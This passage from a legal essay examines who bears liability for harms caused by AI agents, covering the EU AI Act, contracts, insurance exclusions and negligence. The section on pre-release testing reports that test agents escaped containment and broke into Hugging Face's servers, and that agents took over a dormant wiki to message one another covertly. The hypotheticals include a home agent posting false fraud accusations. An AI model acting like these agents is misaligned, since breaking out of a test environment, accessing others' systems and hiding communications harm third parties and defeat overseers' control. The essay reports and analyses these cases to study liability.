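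Consumers have more protection. In the EU and Britain, a standard term does not bind a consumer if it is unfair, which broadly means that it favours the business too heavily and breaches good faith. American courts can refuse to enforce unconscionable terms, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that disclaimers that put all responsibility on users may fail for this reason. A man whose home agent orders 100 kettles may not need any of these rules, because in the EU or Britain he can normally cancel an online purchase from a business within 14 days, though he may have to pay the postage. The retailer has no such right because it bought the goods for its business.

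A contract also cannot take away the rights of people who never signed it. The warehouse visitor, the rejected applicant and regulators are not parties to the vendor's terms, and a manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude what it owes under EU product liability law. Under Article 10 of the Model Law, using an automated system is not by itself an excuse for breaking a legal rule. An indemnity can still determine which company ultimately bears the cost, as long as the company that gave it can pay and the law allows the indemnity to cover that cost.

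### Contracts that ask more of the supplier

Some contracts increase a supplier's duties. In March 2025, a group of procurement specialists backed by the European Commission published revised model clauses for public bodies that buy AI. The clauses are voluntary and come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others.

The clauses turn duties like those in the AI Act, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, into promises to the buyer. The parties describe the system and its intended purpose in an annex, so the supplier cannot easily claim later that it sold something else. If a city council used these clauses to buy a hiring agent, it could enforce the supplier's promises from the day the contract began, even before the AI Act's high-risk duties started.

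But the model clauses leave liability to the rest of the contract. A supplier could promise effective human oversight in one document and cap its liability for breaking that promise at £6,000 in another. A public buyer should negotiate both documents together.

Under Article 25(4) of the AI Act, the vendor of a hiring agent, for example, would have to agree in writing with its component suppliers, including the AI lab, on the information, technical access and other help they will give. Some free and open-source components are exempt, but general-purpose models are not.

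Article 25(4) gives a small vendor a reason to insist on information that a large lab might prefer to withhold. It does not make the lab accept any of the vendor's losses, and if the lab has disclaimed high-risk use, the two may dispute whether it agreed to help at all. The article requires nothing for an agent that only orders stock, because such an agent is probably not high-risk.

### Insurance that excludes AI

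A company that cannot pass a loss to its supplier will usually turn to its insurer. General liability insurance normally pays when a business injures an outsider or damages property, as in the warehouse accident. It does not normally cover the surplus stock, which is the retailer's own trading loss.

In January 2026 Verisk, a company that writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. It defined generative AI broadly, as a machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses. The insurer W. R. Berkley had drafted a wider exclusion for policies that cover professional mistakes and claims against company directors. Its definition of AI closely follows the OECD's 2023 definition. The exclusion applies no matter who used the AI, and it also applies to claims that a company had inadequate AI policies or training.

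Suppose the retailer's general liability policy contains the Verisk exclusion and the injured visitor wins his claim. The office agent's language model wrote the text that sent the robot to the wrong aisle, so the insurer would argue that the injury arose from generative AI. The retailer could reply that the moving robot hurt the visitor, not the text, but American courts often read "arising out of" broadly in insurance policies. If the retailer's old fixed-rule program had sent the same instruction, the exclusion would not apply.

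The retailer would then owe the visitor full compensation without insurance to cover it. It could recover at most £6,000 from the vendor under its contract. A claim under product liability law might be worth more, but only if the vendor's product was defective.

A broad definition does more damage in an insurance policy than in the AI Act. The Act's definition includes some spam filters, but this has almost no effect on their owners. An exclusion in a policy removes cover for everything its definition includes. If an accountant's policy uses Berkley's wording, the insurer could dispute a claim because a spam filter had hidden a client's urgent email.

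Insurers have reason to be cautious because one faulty model could cause losses for thousands of policyholders at once. Some sell separate cover for AI failures. A retailer that buys it should compare the cover's definition of AI with the one in the exclusion. Cover for only "generative AI" would not fill the gap left by an exclusion for every system that infers outputs from inputs.

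## Which harms fall between the definitions?

The vendor, the retailer and the AI lab each have a role that some law defines, even when that law excuses them. These roles fit less well when one company's agent hires another's, when the agent belongs to a private individual, when a model does harm during its developer's own tests, or when a stranger builds an agent from a model that anyone can download. Lawyers disagree about how many of these cases are gaps in the law.

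### Agents that give other agents their purpose

Suppose the office agent pays another company's research agent a few pence to look up a job applicant. The research agent confuses her with a convicted thief of the same name, and the office agent rejects her. The research agent's provider sells it for general web research and forbids its use for employment checks. It became a hiring tool only because the office agent sent it this request.

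The difficulty is that the AI Act defines intended purpose as the use intended "by the provider". Another company can change that purpose and become the provider itself, but a provider has to be a person, a company or a public body. The office agent is none of these, so it can't be the provider, no matter how much of the work it directed. Purposes that emerge inside a single agent raise a similar problem, but in this case two firms sold the software and neither can see the other's records.

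The difficulty is smaller if the office agent delegates to helpers from its own vendor, because the European Commission's May draft would treat them all as one system. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren welcomes this approach but points out that it is limited, because agents under separate control can create a risk together even though no single arrangement of them serves a high-risk purpose. Nugteren wrote the brief as a fellow at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and also works at Microsoft.

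In Schnurr's hospital example, patients can come to harm even when every vendor has done what the Act asks and each of the four systems passes when an authority assesses it alone. After the planned update to the hospital's risk scores, the ward alarms may miss patients who are getting worse. The other two systems can add to the danger. One uses the risk score to help suggest a dose of anaesthetic, so it may now suggest too high a dose for a frail patient. The other uses the alarm system's output to help decide who needs an intensive care bed and who can go home, so it may treat a silent alarm as a sign that a patient who is getting worse can go home.

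Gardhouse and colleagues see this kind of fragmentation as a weakness of the whole Act. The Act assumes that companies can manage their own risks using what firms further up the value chain disclose, but perhaps nobody has a complete view. They think the hardest case is the companies that make the tools agents use, since these companies are often neither model providers nor system providers. The Act relies mainly on contracts to make them cooperate.

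Some of the evidence for dangerous interactions between AI systems is weaker than it sounds. Nugteren cites an experiment in which two language models produced insecure software in 43% of cases when combined, compared with under 3% when they worked separately, and says the failure emerged solely from the interaction. But the study's title, *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, indicates that it was about people combining models on purpose. The study shows that testing models one at a time misses some dangers, but it doesn't show that agents accidentally cause harm together.

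Her evidence about finding the cause is more useful to a claimant. In a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, the best automated method identified the agent responsible for a failed task only 53.5% of the time and the exact step 14.2% of the time. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the logs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of cases. The researchers had every log, but a patient's lawyer would have to obtain them from four vendors and a hospital.

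Still, the Act covers part of this case. Article 72(2) requires providers of high-risk systems to analyse, where relevant, how their systems interact with other AI systems after sale. The hospital, as deployer, must make sure that the data it feeds into a system suits that system's purpose, and a score whose meaning has changed arguably doesn't. The instructions for the scoring system should also list the changes its vendor has planned. But the Act seems to lack a clear duty to warn the other three vendors when the update arrives.

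Older law would probably help the patient. She could sue the hospital for negligence, because it connected the systems and a careful hospital might have retested them after an update. She could also bring a product liability claim against the vendors. The ward system's vendor would struggle to argue that the update was unforeseeable, since it chose to rely on another company's score.

The rejected applicant has no injury to claim for. EU data protection law does require companies to keep personal data accurate and lets her seek compensation if a violation harms her, but she first has to learn that a second agent existed.

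### A private person's agent

A man who runs an agent at home tells it to recover a deposit from a plumber. The agent posts false accusations of fraud on 40 review sites, and the plumber loses customers.

The man has no deployer's duties under the AI Act because his use is a "personal non-professional activity", and most of those duties concern high-risk systems anyway. The vendor is still the provider. According to Nugteren, the Commission's draft guidelines on transparency would require an agent to disclose that it is artificial wherever it is likely to deal with a person. The plumber would therefore know that an AI had written to him, but not whose AI it was.

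A court might read "personal" in the AI Act narrowly. EU data protection law has a similar exception for household activities, and in *Ryneš* (2014) the Court of Justice held that it did not cover a home security camera that also filmed the street. An agent that publishes accusations for anyone to read goes further beyond the household than that camera did. But the AI Act also uses the word "non-professional", and an angry customer's activity is non-professional even when he posts in public.

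Consumer law does little for the plumber because it protects customers from businesses, and here the business is the victim. Product liability law does not compensate for lost trade. That leaves a claim against the man, probably for defamation, since he had the agent write on his behalf. The Munich ruling on Google's summaries suggests that a vendor can also be responsible for what its system writes. But Google displayed those summaries on its own site, whereas the agent posted from the man's accounts.

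Suppose instead that the agent had caused a harm for which liability depends on negligence. The man cannot inspect the software, and nobody has trained him to supervise it. If he gave it sensible instructions and checked on it now and then, he may have been as careful as the law expects. California's AB 316 would not help the claimant, who would still have to show that the man or the vendor was careless.

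Defenders of the exclusion can fairly say that it is deliberate, since few people want inspectors asking households for their AI records, and private law has long dealt with people who injure their neighbours. This defence is good for regulatory duties but weaker for compensation. In Germany, the owner of a pet dog is strictly liable if it bites someone, while the owner of an AI agent is generally liable only if they were at fault. The European Parliament's 2020 proposal on operator liability would have covered the man, because he had some control over the agent and benefited from it.

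### Models that reach outside systems during tests

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also entered real systems during pre-release tests.

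*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that OpenAI's technical report gave the broadest confirmed role to an "internal-only research model". This matters because the AI Act's duties on systemic risk, including the duty to report serious incidents, apply once a developer has placed a model on the market. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examines how far the Act applies to models that a company uses only internally.

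| Words in the Act | Why a test may fall outside | Why it may fall inside |
|---|---|---|
| "Placing on the market" | Nobody outside the company has received the model | The preamble treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service |
| "Putting into service" | A trial may not be use for the "intended purpose", and it may not take place in the EU | The definition includes supply for a company's "own use" |
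| "Sole purpose of scientific research and development" | The developer built and used the model only for research | The developer also wants to improve a product |
| "Testing in real world conditions", which the exemption for testing leaves out | The developer planned a simulation | The agent acted on real companies' systems |

The main argument for covering an unreleased model combines several rows of this table. Engineers give the model tools, which makes it part of an AI system. The company puts that system into service by using it internally. Under the preamble, the model inside the system then counts as being on the market. Each step is plausible, but Pistillo also thinks that research and testing before internal use arguably fall outside the Act. Coverage could therefore depend on whether OpenAI's staff were already using the model for their work in July. Another obstacle is the definition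 of a general-purpose AI model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

Pistillo reads the exemption for scientific research in Article 2(6) narrowly. He compares it with EU chemicals law, where scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and product development is a separate category. By that standard, a company testing a future product is not doing purely scientific research. Other writers compare the exemption with data protection law, whose preamble gives "scientific research" a broad meaning that includes privately funded work. Article 2(8) makes this dispute less important, because it separately exempts research, testing and development of any kind before a model or system goes on the market or into service.

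Article 2(8) does not exempt real-world testing, which the Act defines as temporary testing of a system outside a laboratory or simulated environment "with a view to" gathering data. OpenAI did not set out to gather data from Hugging Face. A developer whose agent reaches real companies by accident may therefore not be testing in real-world conditions, although one that deliberately tries its agent on them is. A regulator could reply that an environment connected to the real internet was never simulated. This seems the better view, because otherwise a developer would benefit from poor containment.

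Even if the regulator won that argument, it would gain little, because losing the exemption does not mean that a model has been placed on the market. Schnurr notes that the Act allows real-world testing of high-risk systems under rules that require a plan, registration and the consent of the people involved, but has no equivalent provision for models.

The AI Office is testing in practice whether the Act covers models that stay in-house. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office had asked both companies for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such models, as Constantin reported in *‘AI must remain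 under human direction’* (2026). Andrš thinks companies cannot assume that these models are outside the Act.

In a separate incident, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another in about 18,000 posts. OpenAI reported the incident to the European Commission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The voluntary code of practice gives developers five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Nobody has shown measurable harm from the wiki incident, so it is unclear which deadline applied, if either did.

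Computer misuse law looks like the obvious alternative. On 29 September a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, as Lotz (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the group relies on a California law against accessing a computer, or causing someone to access it, "knowingly and without permission". The group also cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

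The claimants may struggle to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly", because AB 316 does not prove what anyone at the company knew. OpenAI did not realise for nearly a week that it was responsible for the breach, according to Reuters reporting cited in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026), and this delay helps its defence on that point. The claimants also do not own the computers, so they may have to show that they are entitled to sue. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) found that existing American law may have no clear-cut answer.

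Negligence suits these incidents better, because a claimant needs to show only that a careful lab would have contained its agents or noticed sooner. Before July, a developer might have argued that such a breach was hard to foresee, but that argument will now be very hard to make. A hacked company may still struggle to recover what it spends on investigators and repairs, because courts are often reluctant to compensate for purely financial loss. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026).

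### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models for anyone to download and run. Osmond and Jego argue that the AI Act's division between provider and deployer breaks down when a company turns such a model into an agent, for instance by running it in a loop with access to a live database. In their view, the Act provides no clear way to decide who is liable for the result.

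This overstates the problem, since a company that builds an agent for its own use is both provider and deployer. Osmond and Jego themselves also write elsewhere in the same paper that an agent is "strictly bound" by its instructions and tools, and that if it reads too much personal data, its developer failed to limit its access. If they are right, a claimant should look for whoever set the permissions.

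The definitions treat hobbyists oddly because the definition of "deployer" excludes personal use and the definition of "provider" does not. Someone who builds a home agent from a downloaded model could be its provider on a literal reading, while someone who buys the same agent has no role under the Act. An authority is unlikely to pursue the builder unless he makes something with a high-risk purpose.

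The more serious gap concerns the developer that published the model. The AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, a guide from Hugging Face, says in its introduction that it can be hard to tell when the rules apply. In any case, documentation does not help much once copies are in circulation, because the developer cannot recall them from thousands of private computers, whereas a lab that sells access to a model over the internet can switch it off.

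Product liability law has a similar weakness, because a copy of a model probably leaves the developer's control as soon as someone downloads it. If researchers discover a dangerous flaw a year later, the developer may have no duty to repair those copies, while a competitor that kept its model on its own servers would have one.

Whoever turns the model into a harmful agent can be liable for negligence, and if they meant to commit a crime, prosecutors could charge them under existing law. But they may be hard to find. If the victim sues the developer instead, the developer would argue that a stranger's independent act caused the harm. The victim's case would be stronger if the developer knew that people had stripped the safeguards from its previous model and used it for the same kind of attack.

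Supporters of open models could reasonably argue that this is not a gap, since a crowbar's maker is not normally liable for burglaries committed with it. But an agent does much more of the work of a crime than a crowbar does, and its developer may have tested how well it does that work.

### Identifying each agent and its owner

Nugteren proposes that agents carry verifiable identifiers and keep logs of their dealings with other agents. The best argument for this is that every other remedy depends on finding a defendant. The plumber needs to know whose agent accused him, and the job applicant needs to learn that a research agent was involved. Number plates similarly help identify who was involved in a car crash, but they don't establish who caused it.

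However, the people most worth tracing have the least reason to cooperate, and anyone who builds an agent from a downloaded model can leave out the identifier. Websites could turn away unidentified agents, but then ordinary people might have to reveal who they are to use an agent. A register that could be opened only by court order would largely meet that objection. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that identifiers also would not show who was at fault. Nugteren accepts that the technology is at an early stage and recommends piloting it before making it compulsory.

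### Duties that follow control

Gardhouse and colleagues want regulators to look beyond the model or system to the tools, permissions and interfaces that shape what an agent does. Nugteren would divide testing by what each company can see. Model providers would document how their models are known to interact with others, and the companies that build and use agents would test them in their own settings.

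This approach is attractive because it would place a duty on a company able to prevent the harm, whatever the contract or sales material called that company. Two American state laws, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, already rely less on such labels and base their heaviest duties on what kind of developer a company is. Pistillo notes that California expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. A large developer there cannot avoid that duty by arguing that it never released the model.

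Assigning responsibility by control is difficult because several companies often share control, and sometimes nobody has it. In the hospital, the scoring system's vendor controlled the update and the hospital controlled the connections, but neither controlled how the four systems behaved together. A test of control could also reward a developer for giving control away, for example by publishing its model. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the two state laws cover only large developers, so they may not apply to a smaller firm with a dangerous agent.

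It may be more practical to put a safeguard at a point that all the interactions pass through. In the Flash Crash of 2010, trading programs reacted to one another and wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value within minutes, although, according to Nugteren, no individual system malfunctioned. American regulators responded by having exchanges pause trading in shares whose prices moved too sharply. Similarly, the hospital's information system, which passes scores from one AI system to the next, could hold back a score that falls outside the expected range. Agents that deal with each other across the open internet have no shared point where such a check could be made.

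### Strict liability

Under American law, people who carry out ultrahazardous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, must pay for the harm they cause no matter how careful they were. Porcaro would apply this rule to advanced AI because it creates some risk to digital infrastructure that no precaution can fully remove.

His argument is strongest for developers' tests. Hugging Face did not choose to take part in OpenAI's test and gained nothing from it. OpenAI decided whether to run the test and how to contain it, and it could have bought insurance. Under strict liability, a hacked company would not have to prove what the developer knew or which precaution was neglected, and liability would not depend on whether the model had reached the market.

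The argument is much weaker for everyday agents. American courts usually ask whether an activity is in common use, and ordinary shops now use agents to order stock. England's closest rule comes from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a mill owner's reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. The rule covers dangerous things that escape, but later courts confined it to damage to land.

Strict liability could also stop small groups from publishing models openly, because they could not control everything strangers might do with the models or insure against it. If private owners were strictly liable instead, the plumber might win his case against an owner who could not pay, unless insurance were compulsory.

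### A legal category for agents

Nugteren describes a proposal by Yousefi and colleagues for a "Risk Jump", under which the AI Act would treat any sufficiently autonomous system as high-risk, whatever its purpose. She would refine this by asking whether an agent acts on its own initiative, long after anyone instructed it, and how sensitive its tools are. For example, a tool that moves money would count differently from one that searches the web.

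Such a category would address a weakness in the Act. In Nugteren's version, giving the stock-ordering agent access to the company bank account could by itself trigger testing and oversight. The category would also cover some agents that create risks only in combination, since each agent's own powers could qualify it.

The main objection is that a threshold gives firms a reason to design products that stay just below it. Experts also disagree on how to measure autonomy. A low threshold could require the same paperwork for a shop's harmless scheduling assistant as for an agent that screens job applicants.

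Nugteren suggests that the Commission could use its power under Article 7 to add to the list of high-risk uses. But that power covers only systems meant for the eight areas already on the list, such as employment and education. A rule for autonomous agents in every area would probably need new legislation from the European Parliament and the member states. Unless that legislation also changed the definition of "deployer", the man with the home agent would still have no duties under it.
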